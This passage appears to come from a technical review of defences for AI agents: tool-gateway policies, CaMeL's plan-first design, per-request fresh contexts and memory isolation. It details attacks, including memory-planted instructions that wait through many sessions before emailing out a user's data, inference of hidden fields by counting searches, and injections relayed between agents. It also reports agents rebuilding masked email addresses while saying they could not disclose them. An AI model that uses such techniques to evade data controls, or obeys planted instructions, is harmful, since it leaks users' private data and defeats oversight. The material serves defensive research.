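### What the experiment measured

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version of the gateway, not Redpanda's product. They built mock versions of Jira, which tracks issues in software projects, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT departments, and filled them with invented records. They ran 71 tasks on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each of the 17 conditions paired one model with one set of defences, and the team ran every task three times in each condition, for a total of 3,621 trials. They fixed the tasks, policies and scoring code beforehand. In 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker who read each reply and rephrased the request, for up to 15 turns.

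Software recorded a "trace failure" if protected data entered the model's context, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change reached the service. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent had done the requested job, with GPT-5 as a second judge. A trial counted as "safe-useful" if the agent did the allowed work, made the expected tool call, had no trace failure and revealed no protected fact, even in other words.

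The table gives the rates across all four models. The agents in the first column had only a short description of their role and tools. Those in the second had six data-handling rules in their prompt, and those in the third had the same rules plus OBPE.

| Outcome | No rules | Rules in prompt | Rules in prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
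| Exact protected value in answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change to the service | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt made the agents far less likely to reveal protected data in their answers, but they still read it into their context almost as often as before.

Most of the failures counted in the fall from 57.6% to 0.2% are exposures. No prompt can remove a field from a record that a tool has already returned, so agents without OBPE were bound to do badly on this measure. Leaks in answers fell from 3.7% to 0.2%, and forbidden changes fell from 5.5% to zero. Exposure still matters, because a later call can send the data out and anyone who hijacks the agent can use whatever it has read. In the 20 tasks with an attacker, trace failures occurred in 74.9% of the completed runs without OBPE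 and 0.9% of those with it. The first judge found a protected fact in 39 of 230 answers without OBPE and 3 of 226 with it.

The raw difference of 57.4 points also overstates the typical benefit, because many tasks were variants of one another. The tasks fell into 35 scenarios, of which 23 had a single task and the largest had 12. Millstone and colleagues had planned in advance a comparison that pairs identical tasks and gives every scenario equal weight. By that measure, OBPE reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. Safe-useful completion rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2) according to the first judge and 19.1 points (6.9 to 32.2) according to the second. OBPE had fewer trace failures in 23 of the 34 comparable scenarios and tied in the other 11.

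### Which work the gateway blocked

Task fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, and it would be easy to conclude that the gateway wrongly blocks about one legitimate request in five. The breakdown by task doesn't support that. On the five tasks whose calls OBPE should pass unchanged, agents behind the gateway fulfilled 90.0%. On the 54 tasks where OBPE should narrow or filter something, they fulfilled 71.7%. On the ten tasks it should deny and the two it should defer, they fulfilled none. Weighted by the number of tasks, these rates give the overall figure:

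$$\frac{5 \times 90.0\% + 54 \times 71.7\% + 12 \times 0\%}{71} \approx 60.9\%.$$

The judges expected the agent to complete the requested operation even when the policy forbade it, so the agent lost credit whenever the gateway correctly stopped a forbidden update. If the agents without OBPE fulfilled those 12 tasks at their average rate of 79.1%, they account for about 13 of the 18 points lost. The two deferred tasks could not succeed because the test version of the gateway can hold a call but can't send it after someone approves.

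A false-denial rate is the share of legitimate requests that a gateway wrongly refuses. Measuring it requires ordinary traffic, most of which a sensible policy would leave alone. Here the policy was meant to intervene in 66 of 71 tasks, and Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining five are too few to estimate the rate. A bank or hospital would therefore have to measure it on its own requests.

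Much of the work agents did without the gateway broke the policy. With only the rules in the prompt, they fulfilled 79.1% of tasks but were safe-useful, meaning they fulfilled the task and met the safety conditions, in only 22.0%. With OBPE, they fulfilled 60.9% of tasks and were safe-useful in 58.9%, so nearly all the work they finished met the safety conditions.

Filtering can cause errors that none of these scores measures separately, because an agent may mistake a filtered list for a complete one. If the clinic's gateway removed a restricted drug from a patient's medication list, an assistant might tell a doctor that nothing on the list interacts with a new prescription. A note that an entry is missing would prevent this mistake but would also reveal that the patient takes something confidential.

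### Which parts of the gateway mattered

Millstone and colleagues switched the mechanisms on one after another for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find out what each contributed. They kept the six rules in the model's prompt. Without OBPE, 38.1% of its trials had no trace failure.

| Mechanisms switched on | No trace failure | Task fulfilled | Safe-useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, narrowed queries, filtered records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
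| + removal of fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| + masking of whole fields, limits on writing | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| + masking of patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

The first row resembles the gateways in the previous section, which decide whether a call may run and on which records. These checks were a small improvement on the prompt alone, because a record that the agent may open can still contain a field it shouldn't read. In the paired analysis, removing fields reduced failures by a further 9.9 points, masking fields and limiting writes together by 7.8, and masking patterns by 11.5. The experiment can't separate the effect of masking fields from that of limiting writes. The 100% in the last row applies to the secrets in these tasks, and a password in an unfamiliar format could still get past the patterns.

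An operator could instead leave the tools unchanged and have a second model check what the agent writes. The team tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a reviewer that could replace any of Sonnet's messages. Trace failures occurred in 58.6% of these trials and in none with OBPE. That comparison favours OBPE by design, since the reviewer acts only after the agent has taken in the data and changed the service. The comparison of useful work is fairer, and the reviewer did worse there too. Agents fulfilled 58.7% of tasks with the reviewer and 66.2% with OBPE, partly because the reviewer sometimes replaced a good answer with a refusal. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls, while OBPE needed none.

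### How far to trust the figures

The mock services had a defect: when the gateway added its own conditions to the agent's query, the mock sometimes failed to process the combined query and ran a simpler one instead. This affected 116 trials in the main comparison, and in 65 of them the simpler query matched more records than it should have. Without those 116 trials, the reduction in trace failures is 40.5 points instead of 41.2, and the gains in safe-useful completion are 21.4 and 18.2 points, so the defect did not produce the result. A real service could misread a rewritten query in the same way. OBPE's rules require the gateway to refuse a call if it can't be sure that both its conditions and the agent's will apply.

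Another 39 trials never finished, nearly all because of a bug in the program that ran the attacker. If every unknown security outcome in the main comparison had gone against OBPE, the estimated reduction would still be large, at 33.8 points.

The commercial interest is harder to correct for. The same team wrote the gateway, the policies, the tasks and the definition of failure, so the test covers exactly the data they had configured the gateway to protect. A real organisation will forget some fields and mislabel others. Millstone and colleagues did release the code, policies and full transcripts, so outsiders can check the scoring or add harder tasks.

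### What got through

Across 1,065 trials with every mechanism on, four final answers contained an exact email address that the gateway had kept out of the context. The agents reconstructed the addresses from permitted data by combining a person's name with the organisation's address format, in some cases while explaining why they could not disclose the address.

In another trial, an agent got information about a hidden field by counting search results. The gateway masked email addresses in responses but still let the agent use them in search conditions. A search for addresses containing "@partner" returned two records, and searches for "yara" and "singh" returned one each. The agent learned what some addresses contained without seeing any of them. Millstone and colleagues compare this to the "tracker", a 1970s attack on statistical databases that combines several harmless totals to reveal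 one person's data.

Counting can be very efficient. If an agent can ask whether a hidden value lies in the first half of the remaining possibilities, each answer halves them, and a value with $N$ possibilities takes at most

$$\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$$

questions. Suppose the clinic hides diagnoses but lets its assistant count patients by name and by range of diagnosis code. With 1,000 codes, ten counts would identify the diagnosis of any patient with a unique name and a single code. Every one of those calls would comply with the policy.

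The gateway could refuse all searches on hidden fields, but that would also break legitimate rules that use a hidden field to decide which records an agent may see. To avoid this, it would have to distinguish the policy's conditions from the agent's. Other possible defences, none of which the team tested, are rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups, and limiting how many related questions an agent may ask.

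The software that recorded trace failures did not flag the counting trial because no protected value appeared anywhere, but one judge marked it as a disclosure. The judges found a protected fact in 1.6% and 2.1% of answers with OBPE, and those rates are a better measure than the 0.2% of how often protected information got through.

### CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance

OBPE limits what an agent can read and change, but a hijacked agent can still choose its next step within those limits. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL to stop untrusted text from determining that step. As described earlier, an attacker's message got the wrong person access to a front door under CaMeL.

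Like the design by Jacob and colleagues, CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Here that model, the planning model, reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program. The quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. For a message to the clinic, the program might be:

```python
message = read_message(message_id)
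slot = ask_quarantined_model("Which slot does the patient want?", message)
book_slot(patient_id, slot)
```

The planning model writes all three lines before anything opens the message, and it never sees the message's contents. An injected paragraph can change the value of `slot`, but it can't add a fourth line that emails the clinic's records. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means outside data may decide which branch of the program runs, but only among branches the planning model wrote.

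A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check those origins against a policy, such as one that forbids emailing private data to anyone not allowed to read it. These policies deal with attacks like the one on the front door, where the program takes the correct steps with a wrong value.

The drawback is that the program has to anticipate every step a task will need. If the patient writes that she wants to come right after her husband's appointment, the agent needs to look up his appointment, and the program above has no line for that. An ordinary agent would notice and make another tool call. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL failed for this reason.

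### How much work CaMeL blocks

Several teams tested CaMeL again in 2026, mostly on AgentDojo or versions of it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the original code and policies on 57 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, from the bank, the Slack account and the travel agency. Peters-Gill and colleagues used all 97 tasks but divided the tools among several cooperating agents, each running CaMeL with no policies turned on. The table shows how many legitimate tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

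| Evaluation | Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, policies on | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, policies off | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
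| | Claude Fable 5, refused tasks excluded | 91.1% | 84.4% |

With the policies on, CaMeL roughly halved average utility, from 73.4% to 37.2%. With the policies off, the two strongest models lost far less, 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.7 for Fable 5, presumably because they write programs that cover more cases in advance. But on a separate test about maintaining industrial equipment, Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%. Its score in the table also covers only 45 of the 97 tasks. It refused the other 52, perhaps because it classified the test as an attack.

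*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policies halves its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The encouraging results for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are therefore for a weaker version of the defence without those policies, which stops an attacker from adding steps but not from changing the values in them. One of the people behind CaMeL also co-wrote that evaluation.

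AgentDojo is an easy test for a design that plans ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, whereas all 60 tasks in their own benchmark do. For instance, a shop may ask the agent to log in before it pays, or send a one-time code by email. Four models completed between 10% and 60% of AgentDyn's tasks without CaMeL, and none with it.

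That zero comes from a test made up entirely of the tasks CaMeL handles worst, so its score on a real workload would probably fall between its scores on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn runs because it would have needed extensive new policies. Some of the researchers behind these two evaluations have also developed competing defences, so their interest is opposite to that of CaMeL's creators.

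### How much harm CaMeL prevents

The security results are more consistent. Ma and colleagues attacked each defence first with AgentDojo's fixed text and then with text that another model rewrote after seeing which attempts had worked. With CaMeL, neither attack succeeded more than 1.8% of the time on any model, and every success was in the travel agency tasks. PIGuard, a filter that removes sentences that look like injections, blocked all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed. Rewriting helps attacks get past a filter because the filter relies on wording, whereas CaMeL's planning model never reads the attacker's text.

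How much this protection adds depends on the model. Rewritten attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and never with CaMeL. For Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL lowered the rate only from 1.8% to 0.5% and reduced utility by 30 points. An operator would accept that loss of utility only where a single successful attack would be very harmful, or where stronger attacks than these are likely.

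Results were similar in a smaller test reported in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026). Newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which has a language model find and delete injected instructions, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. These percentages are consistent with a sample of about 40 cases, in which 2.5% and 7.5% would be one and three successful attacks. The difference in security between CaMeL and PromptArmor could therefore easily be chance, but the difference in tasks completed is too large to be chance.

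CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't automatically hold when agents delegate work to each other. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, every agent ran CaMeL correctly. One agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, and another was supposed to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the first agent as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the sending agent, whose planning model treated it as an instruction and emailed the details to an outside address. Passing such data through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read stopped all attacks of this kind in their tests, but lowered GPT-5.5's utility from 73.2% to 66.0%.

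### Where the two sets of measurements agree

OBPE and CaMeL restrict different things, and their tests count different failures, so nobody can rank the two from these numbers. The lost work isn't comparable either, because some of the tasks agents failed behind OBPE were ones the policy was supposed to stop, while every AgentDojo task CaMeL failed was legitimate.

Even so, in both sets of results, the failures that the rules directly forbid were close to zero for strong and weak models alike, and persistent attackers made little difference. In both, the amount of work blocked depended on how well someone could state in advance what a task needs. Agents behind OBPE did well on calls that the policy didn't change and worse on calls where it removed data. CaMeL kept agents from completing some tasks on AgentDojo, where most plans are predictable, and all tasks on AgentDyn, where no plans are.

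CaMeL's leaks are similar too. Garby and colleagues point out that when CaMeL's policy blocks an attempt, the refusal can depend on a secret, such as whether a bank balance exceeds some amount. CaMeL then tries again, so a program that changes the condition on each attempt can extract the whole secret one yes-or-no result at a time, much as the agent behind OBPE did with counts. CaMeL can also fail to track a secret that determines which line of a program does *not* run. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that would have marked the variable as secret never runs, so the program can send it anywhere. Both leaks should be hard to exploit because an attacker can't write CaMeL's programs, but CaMeL's tracking can't guarantee secrecy while these leaks exist.

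Finally, both designs require a description of each tool's output in advance. OBPE can't remove a field that nobody has declared, and CaMeL's planning model has to write code for results it will never receive. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add output descriptions to every tool in their tests. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared the structure of their output. An organisation that adopts either design will probably have to write these descriptions for most of its tools and update them when the tools change.

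## What does a fresh context for each request prevent?

Tool limits apply to individual calls and tasks. An agent that keeps notes can still carry an attacker's text from one task into the next, and each call it then makes may comply with the policy. A fresh context for each request is meant to prevent this carryover.

### Where an agent's state can live

State is any information from an earlier step that can affect a later one. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, count transcripts, summaries and retrieved text as state, but not the model's parameters. Clearing an agent's state requires removing more than the items they list.

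| Where the state is | Example from the clinic | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Every message and tool result since the session began | Ending the session |
| Memory store | A saved note that a patient prefers mornings | Emptying the store, including summaries and indexes made from it |
| Working files | Notes, scripts and downloads in the agent's folder | Discarding the sandbox |
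| Caches | A stored answer that the software reuses for similar questions | Deleting the entries |
| The outside world | Appointments, comments in records, sent emails | Undoing each change, where that is possible |

Some of the ways text carries over between requests are easy to miss. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which analyses coding agents as if they were operating systems, found that notes an agent writes to files are read back as instructions in later sessions, and that nothing protects them from tampering. OpenClaw, the agent program with the tool-list flaw described earlier, has a "heartbeat" that runs background work in the same session as the user's conversation. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) showed that text the agent reads during this work can enter the conversation unnoticed and later reach long-term memory. A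 fix that developers proposed in February 2026 trims routine entries from the transcript but leaves the session shared.

### One request from creation to destruction

When a patient's message arrives, the clinic's software creates an empty context in a new sandbox. It loads the standing instructions, the descriptions of the permitted tools and this one message. If the agent needs the patient's current appointment, it calls a tool to look it up. When the model finishes, the software updates the booking system and replies to the patient. It then destroys the context, the files in the sandbox and any cache entries, and the short-lived credentials issued for the request expire.

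Fresh contexts are harder to use in conversations, because a reply can depend on earlier messages. Suppose the assistant offers Tuesday at nine or Thursday at ten, and the patient answers "the second one". If the context contains only that answer, the model can't tell which slot the patient chose. The designer can treat the whole conversation as one request, but then an injected paragraph stays in the context until the conversation ends. Or the software can save the two offered slots as typed values, which can't contain an attacker's sentences, and load them with the patient's reply.

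Loading too much into a fresh context undoes the benefit. If the software starts every request by loading a patient's entire correspondence, it also reloads any old injection in that correspondence.

### What emptying the memory does

The notation in Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), *MemoryDojo*, makes the effect precise. Before session $t$, the software searches the memory left by the previous session for entries that suit the user's request $x_t$, and adds what it finds to the context:

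$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t).$$

After the session, it updates the memory with the record $\tau_t$ of the request, the tool calls, their results and the reply:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

Suppose an attacker appends text $p$ to a tool result in session $t_0$. The text becomes part of $\tau_{t_0}$, so the update $U$ may store it in $M_{t_0}$, and the search $\rho$ may add it to the model's context in any later session. If the software forces $M_t = \varnothing$ after every session, then $c_t = \rho(\varnothing, x_t)$ contains nothing from an earlier session. The text then can't reach a later session through $M$, whatever the model, the wording of $p$ or the method of storing or searching.

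The two equations leave out the outside world. Let $E_t$ denote the inboxes, records and files after session $t$. The next session can also read from $E_t$, and emptying $M_t$ does not change $E_t$.

### What MemoryDojo measured

MemoryDojo joins AgentDojo's tasks into 155 sequences of sessions, called trajectories. Of these, 93 stay in one setting, such as the bank, and 31 mix all four settings. The other 31 also mix all four but start with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation already in memory. Each session gets a new context window plus whatever the memory system supplies. In the main test, the attacker's text appears once, in a tool result during the first session, and the researchers then check whether the agent does what the attacker wanted in later sessions.

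They tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. They first used ordinary attack text, then text that another model had revised over several rounds to suit each system. The table shows the results for the 93 single-setting trajectories. All columns except the last are for the ordinary text.

| Memory system | Text stored | Obeyed in the same session | Later tasks affected | Runs affected later | Runs affected later, revised text |
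|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 25.3% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 23.1% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 24.2% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 21.0% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 23.1% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Four of the systems stored the attacker's text almost every time, so most of the difference arose after storage. Graphiti's search returns short facts about how things are related, and it retrieved the text in only a third of later tasks. A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, retrieved it in 90%. Few Letta runs were affected, but in those the agent obeyed the text in task after task.

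These figures allow a rough estimate of how many hijacked tasks a fresh context would prevent. The 93 trajectories contain 802 sessions, so on average 7.6 sessions follow the first. With A-MEM, the attacker succeeds in 21.0% of those later sessions, which is 1.6 hijacked tasks per run, compared with 0.25 in the session where the agent read the text. Across all five systems, by the same calculation, between 72% and 87% of the attacker's successes occur in later sessions. Without memory, nearly all of those would disappear, because the text appeared only once and could return only through something the agent had written into the simulated accounts. The share of successes in later sessions would be higher for an agent that works through hundreds of tasks and lower for one that does two or three.

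Text revised for a memory system can also be harder to notice at first. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the revised text in the same session 4.3% of the time, down from 23.1%, but more runs were affected later. Filling the memory with ordinary material weakened the attack but did not always stop it. In the trajectories that began with about 50 ordinary sessions, later behaviour changed in 45.2% of runs with Memora, 12.9% with Graphiti and none with Letta.

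Two other teams report higher rates. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, hid instructions in emails to personal assistants. Five agent designs stored them about 98% of the time, and about 60% took effect later. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used documents to plant false memories about the user, and GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them. Both teams designed their later requests around the planted memory, so their rates are closer to a worst case than to typical use. Rates also depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 15 of 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions.

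A good score on a test without memory is therefore weak evidence about an agent with memory. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that even when attacks within a single interaction rarely succeeded, agents were still vulnerable to attacks planted in one interaction and triggered in another. The most vulnerable form of state was reusable skills, which are procedures an agent saves and loads again for similar tasks.

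An operator could filter what goes into an agent's memory instead of erasing it, but filters have trouble with text that software has already rewritten. Wang and colleagues had an agent post hostile messages in a discussion and had a model summarise them. The summaries passed a standard toxicity filter, yet agents that read them wrote more hostile replies than agents that read summaries of a neutral discussion. Cleaning the messages before summarising them worked much better than cleaning the summary. The experiment concerned rudeness, not planted commands, and part of it used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. It still illustrates an advantage of erasing the memory, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a stored sentence is dangerous.

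### What an empty memory leaves open

A fresh context for each request does not stop an injection that acts within the same request in which the agent reads it. In MemoryDojo, this happened in 21% to 25% of runs with the ordinary text. Only the model's own resistance and the limits on tools can reduce that rate.

If the paragraph posing as a note from the IT department stays in a patient's file, every request that opens the file loads it again and gives the attacker another attempt. MemoryDojo's figures don't cover this, because the attack text appears only once. An agent without memory is even at a disadvantage here, since it can't recall refusing the same paragraph yesterday. The refusal has to be recorded outside the agent, for example as a mark on the document that makes the gateway withhold it.

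The agent may also write the text somewhere outside its own memory and read it again later, as the meeting agent described earlier could with its calendar. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Das and colleagues gave agents harmful goals through their standing instructions. With the memory feature switched off, some agents passed those goals to later agents through shared files. If the clinic's booking tool has a free-text comment field, replacing it with a list of fixed choices would stop the agent from saving the text there, but staff would lose comments they may find useful.

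This kind of sharing can happen by accident. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined 14 agent deployments in public code and found shared accounts and folders that could connect supposedly separate runs. In a coding test, one attempt could overwrite another's result files.

### Leaks between users with no attacker

An agent's memory can do harm even when all its users are honest. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory whose members share one agent. A student asks it to remember that she will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment. Another student later asks who is free on Friday, and the answer may draw on the first student's private information.

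*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem, in which one user's conventions cause wrong answers for another. One agent in the study, EHRAgent, writes code to query hospital databases and stores past questions and solutions in a memory shared by all users. Suppose a user asks how many patients came last year and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. Another user later asks the same question but means the calendar year. The agent applies the stored definition and answers two when the correct answer is zero.

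The team wrote 34 conventions of this kind, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, such as rounding costs to whole numbers or counting each patient once. They paired each convention with up to three tasks from other users. The agent had completed all of these tasks correctly without the convention. With the convention in shared memory, the result changed in 59.6% of runs on one hospital database and 70.7% on another. In a simulated Slack workspace where the agent could see everyone's history, the result changed in 57.4% of runs.

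These rates are for pairs chosen because they might interfere, and the model was GPT-4o, which is long out of date, so they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in a hospital on an ordinary day. The errors were hard to notice, though. On the second database, nearly all of them were confident wrong answers, and only a few were visible failures.

Yang, Li and colleagues then had a model strip personal conventions from each interaction before the software saved it. In Slack, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases it fell only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%, because the saved program code still contained the convention after the sentence describing it was removed. A new context for each request would have kept both the sentence and the code from the later user's agent.

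### Separate stores or no store

A clinic could also keep memory but give each patient a separate store. Lin and colleagues report on MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that traced leaks between simulated users to searches over a pooled memory. Splitting the store by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result before the model saw it blocked that path, and any one of the three was enough. Lin and colleagues state the general rule as

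$$R(q, \pi, M_t) \subseteq \{\, m \in M_t : \pi \in \text{scope}(m) \,\},$$

where $R$ is whatever the search returns for query $q$ from person $\pi$, and $\text{scope}(m)$ is the set of people allowed to see entry $m$. An empty memory satisfies this automatically. Separate stores satisfy it only if every entry has the right scope and every route to the data applies the rule.

Developers have got both conditions wrong. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that used a language model to extract facts from users' notes. The extracted facts lost their owner's name, and the system let everyone read entries without an owner, so one user's meeting plans became available to everybody. The developers found the fault before any outside user was exposed and fixed it with one line of code. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a memory service's search function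 leaked in 44% of 164 probes that should have returned nothing, and missed 14% of the 28 entries it should have found. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, warns that a cache that reuses answers for similar questions can also give one customer another's data, unless the cache key includes the customer's identity.

Even perfect separation leaves some risks that erasure removes. An attacker's text in one patient's store can keep affecting that patient. The agent can also combine things the patient said months apart. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests this with 288 invented cases in which no single session contains the sensitive fact but several together reveal it. In the simulations in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), memory improved the agent's answers but, by the later sessions, also increased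 what someone could infer about the user. In a pilot with eight people, the agent inferred more new personal details about each of them with memory on than with it off, although they had been told not to state any.

Separate stores are a reasonable choice where continuity matters a lot and the worst leak would only be embarrassing. For the clinic, the case for erasure is stronger, because facts that need to last, such as a patient's allergies, already go in the medical record, where staff can read and correct them.

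### When the agent forgets and the provider does not

An agent forgets a request when nothing from it can enter a later context. This protects later requests from earlier ones, but copies of the request may still exist in the clinic's logs, in the gateway's records and at the company that runs the model. Someone could still steal a patient's messages from a log, or a court could order the company to hand them over.

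An agent can also produce data that its user has deleted. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, opened accounts with five commercial assistants in June and July 2026 and chatted as two invented people with unusual personal details. They then deleted all memory and chat history and asked about each detail directly. ChatGPT still gave the right answer 26.7% of the time, Copilot 23.8% and Replika 13.4%. Claude did so 0.6% of the time and Gemini never, although indirect questions got a few details out of both. A few correct answers may have been guesses, and an outside audit can't establish where the data remained. Before deletion, direct questions also revealed more of the details than the products' own memory pages did, by about 21 percentage points on average.

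Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) that a persistent agent may copy the same information into summaries, search indexes and caches, so deleting the original record may not be enough. Deleting everything derived from that record can destroy a great deal. Lin and colleagues cite LinEra, a system that tracks which sources each stored memory came from. Forgetting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the software had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. A context that lasts for one request leaves no derived copies to delete, provided that the software saves nothing from it.

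Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need a larger model than an Apple device can run, and it is designed so that the provider doesn't retain the data either. In the design Apple published in June 2024, the device encrypts each request so that only particular servers can read it. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Administrators cannot log in to the servers remotely, and log entries can leave the servers only if Apple has specified and reviewed their type in advance. Each server also creates a new encryption key for its storage whenever it restarts and never saves the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

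Apple makes some of this verifiable. It publishes a fingerprint of every version of the server software in a public log, and a device sends its request only to servers that can prove, through their hardware, that they run a listed version. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

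Private Cloud Compute addresses what data the provider keeps, but it doesn't protect against prompt injection. The user's device still holds the messages, and the model reads a message containing injected instructions every time the device sends it.

A clinic may have to show who opened a record and why, so it can't delete everything. It can destroy the model's context and keep the gateway's log of calls and decisions, which records which patient's file the assistant opened and when, but not the file's contents. The assistant should have no tool that reads this log, because it could then look up every patient it has served.

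## What does an agent lose when it cannot remember?

An agent that starts every request with an empty context can't build on earlier requests. Users may have to repeat their preferences, and the agent may repeat its work and mistakes. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in an email assistant, and also measured an attack that memory makes possible.

### An attack that waits through a hundred sessions

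The attacker sends the user one email with hidden instructions to wait until the user brings up a sensitive subject, then email the user's message to the attacker. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, the instructions end up in its memory. Later, the user mentions her income while asking about a tax return, and the assistant sends the attacker her message. The test covers finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity documents. An attack counts as successful only if all the personal details in the user's message reach the attacker.

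Das and colleagues gave the assistant four kinds of memory in turn. A sliding window keeps the conversation history in the context and drops the oldest text when the context is full. Retrieval memory cuts past conversations into 512-character pieces and loads the eight that best match the user's new message. Explicit memory is a list of notes that the assistant writes and the user can inspect. Mem0, one of the systems in MemoryDojo, has a model condense conversations into short facts and loads the ten most relevant.

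A program tuned the attack emails to each memory and defence over up to 40 rounds. In each round, a model wrote eight variants, and the program tested them on the assistant and based the next round on the best ones. Das and colleagues then tested the winning email on cases not used in the tuning. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, no defence, and 100 harmless sessions between the email and the sensitive question, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the memory, and the delay did not noticeably weaken it.

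Some newer models resist the attack without any defence. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reran the test in *PerMIT* and recorded no successes against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 with any of the four memories. But with a sliding window, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against Kimi K2.5 and 75% against Gemma 4 31B. Each figure is based on 20 cases, and zero successes in 20 independent cases would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 14%.

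### Which step each defence blocks

The attack works only if the text enters the memory, returns to the context in the sensitive session, and makes the assistant send an email. Das and colleagues tested four defences that each interfere with one of these steps.

Two of them keep the text out of memory. One stores only what the user typed, which excludes emails but also everything the assistant said. The other allows the assistant's replies into memory but stops all writing to memory for the rest of a session once the assistant has read the inbox.

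Limiting each memory entry to 80 characters makes it harder for the assistant to retrieve an attacker's full instruction. The part that mentions tax and the part that gives the attacker's address may be stored in separate entries, so the assistant may load one without the other. An instruction of 80 characters or fewer still fits in a single entry.

The information-flow policy lets the text into memory and blocks the sending. It labels each session and each memory entry as trusted or untrusted. Reading the inbox makes a session untrusted, anything the assistant stores in an untrusted session is untrusted, and loading an untrusted entry makes the new session untrusted as well. The tools that send email work only in trusted sessions. If session $s_1$ reads the malicious email and stores the text $m$, and a later session $s_2$ loads $m$, then

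$$s_1 \text{ untrusted} \Rightarrow m \text{ untrusted} \Rightarrow s_2 \text{ untrusted} \Rightarrow \text{no sending in } s_2.$$

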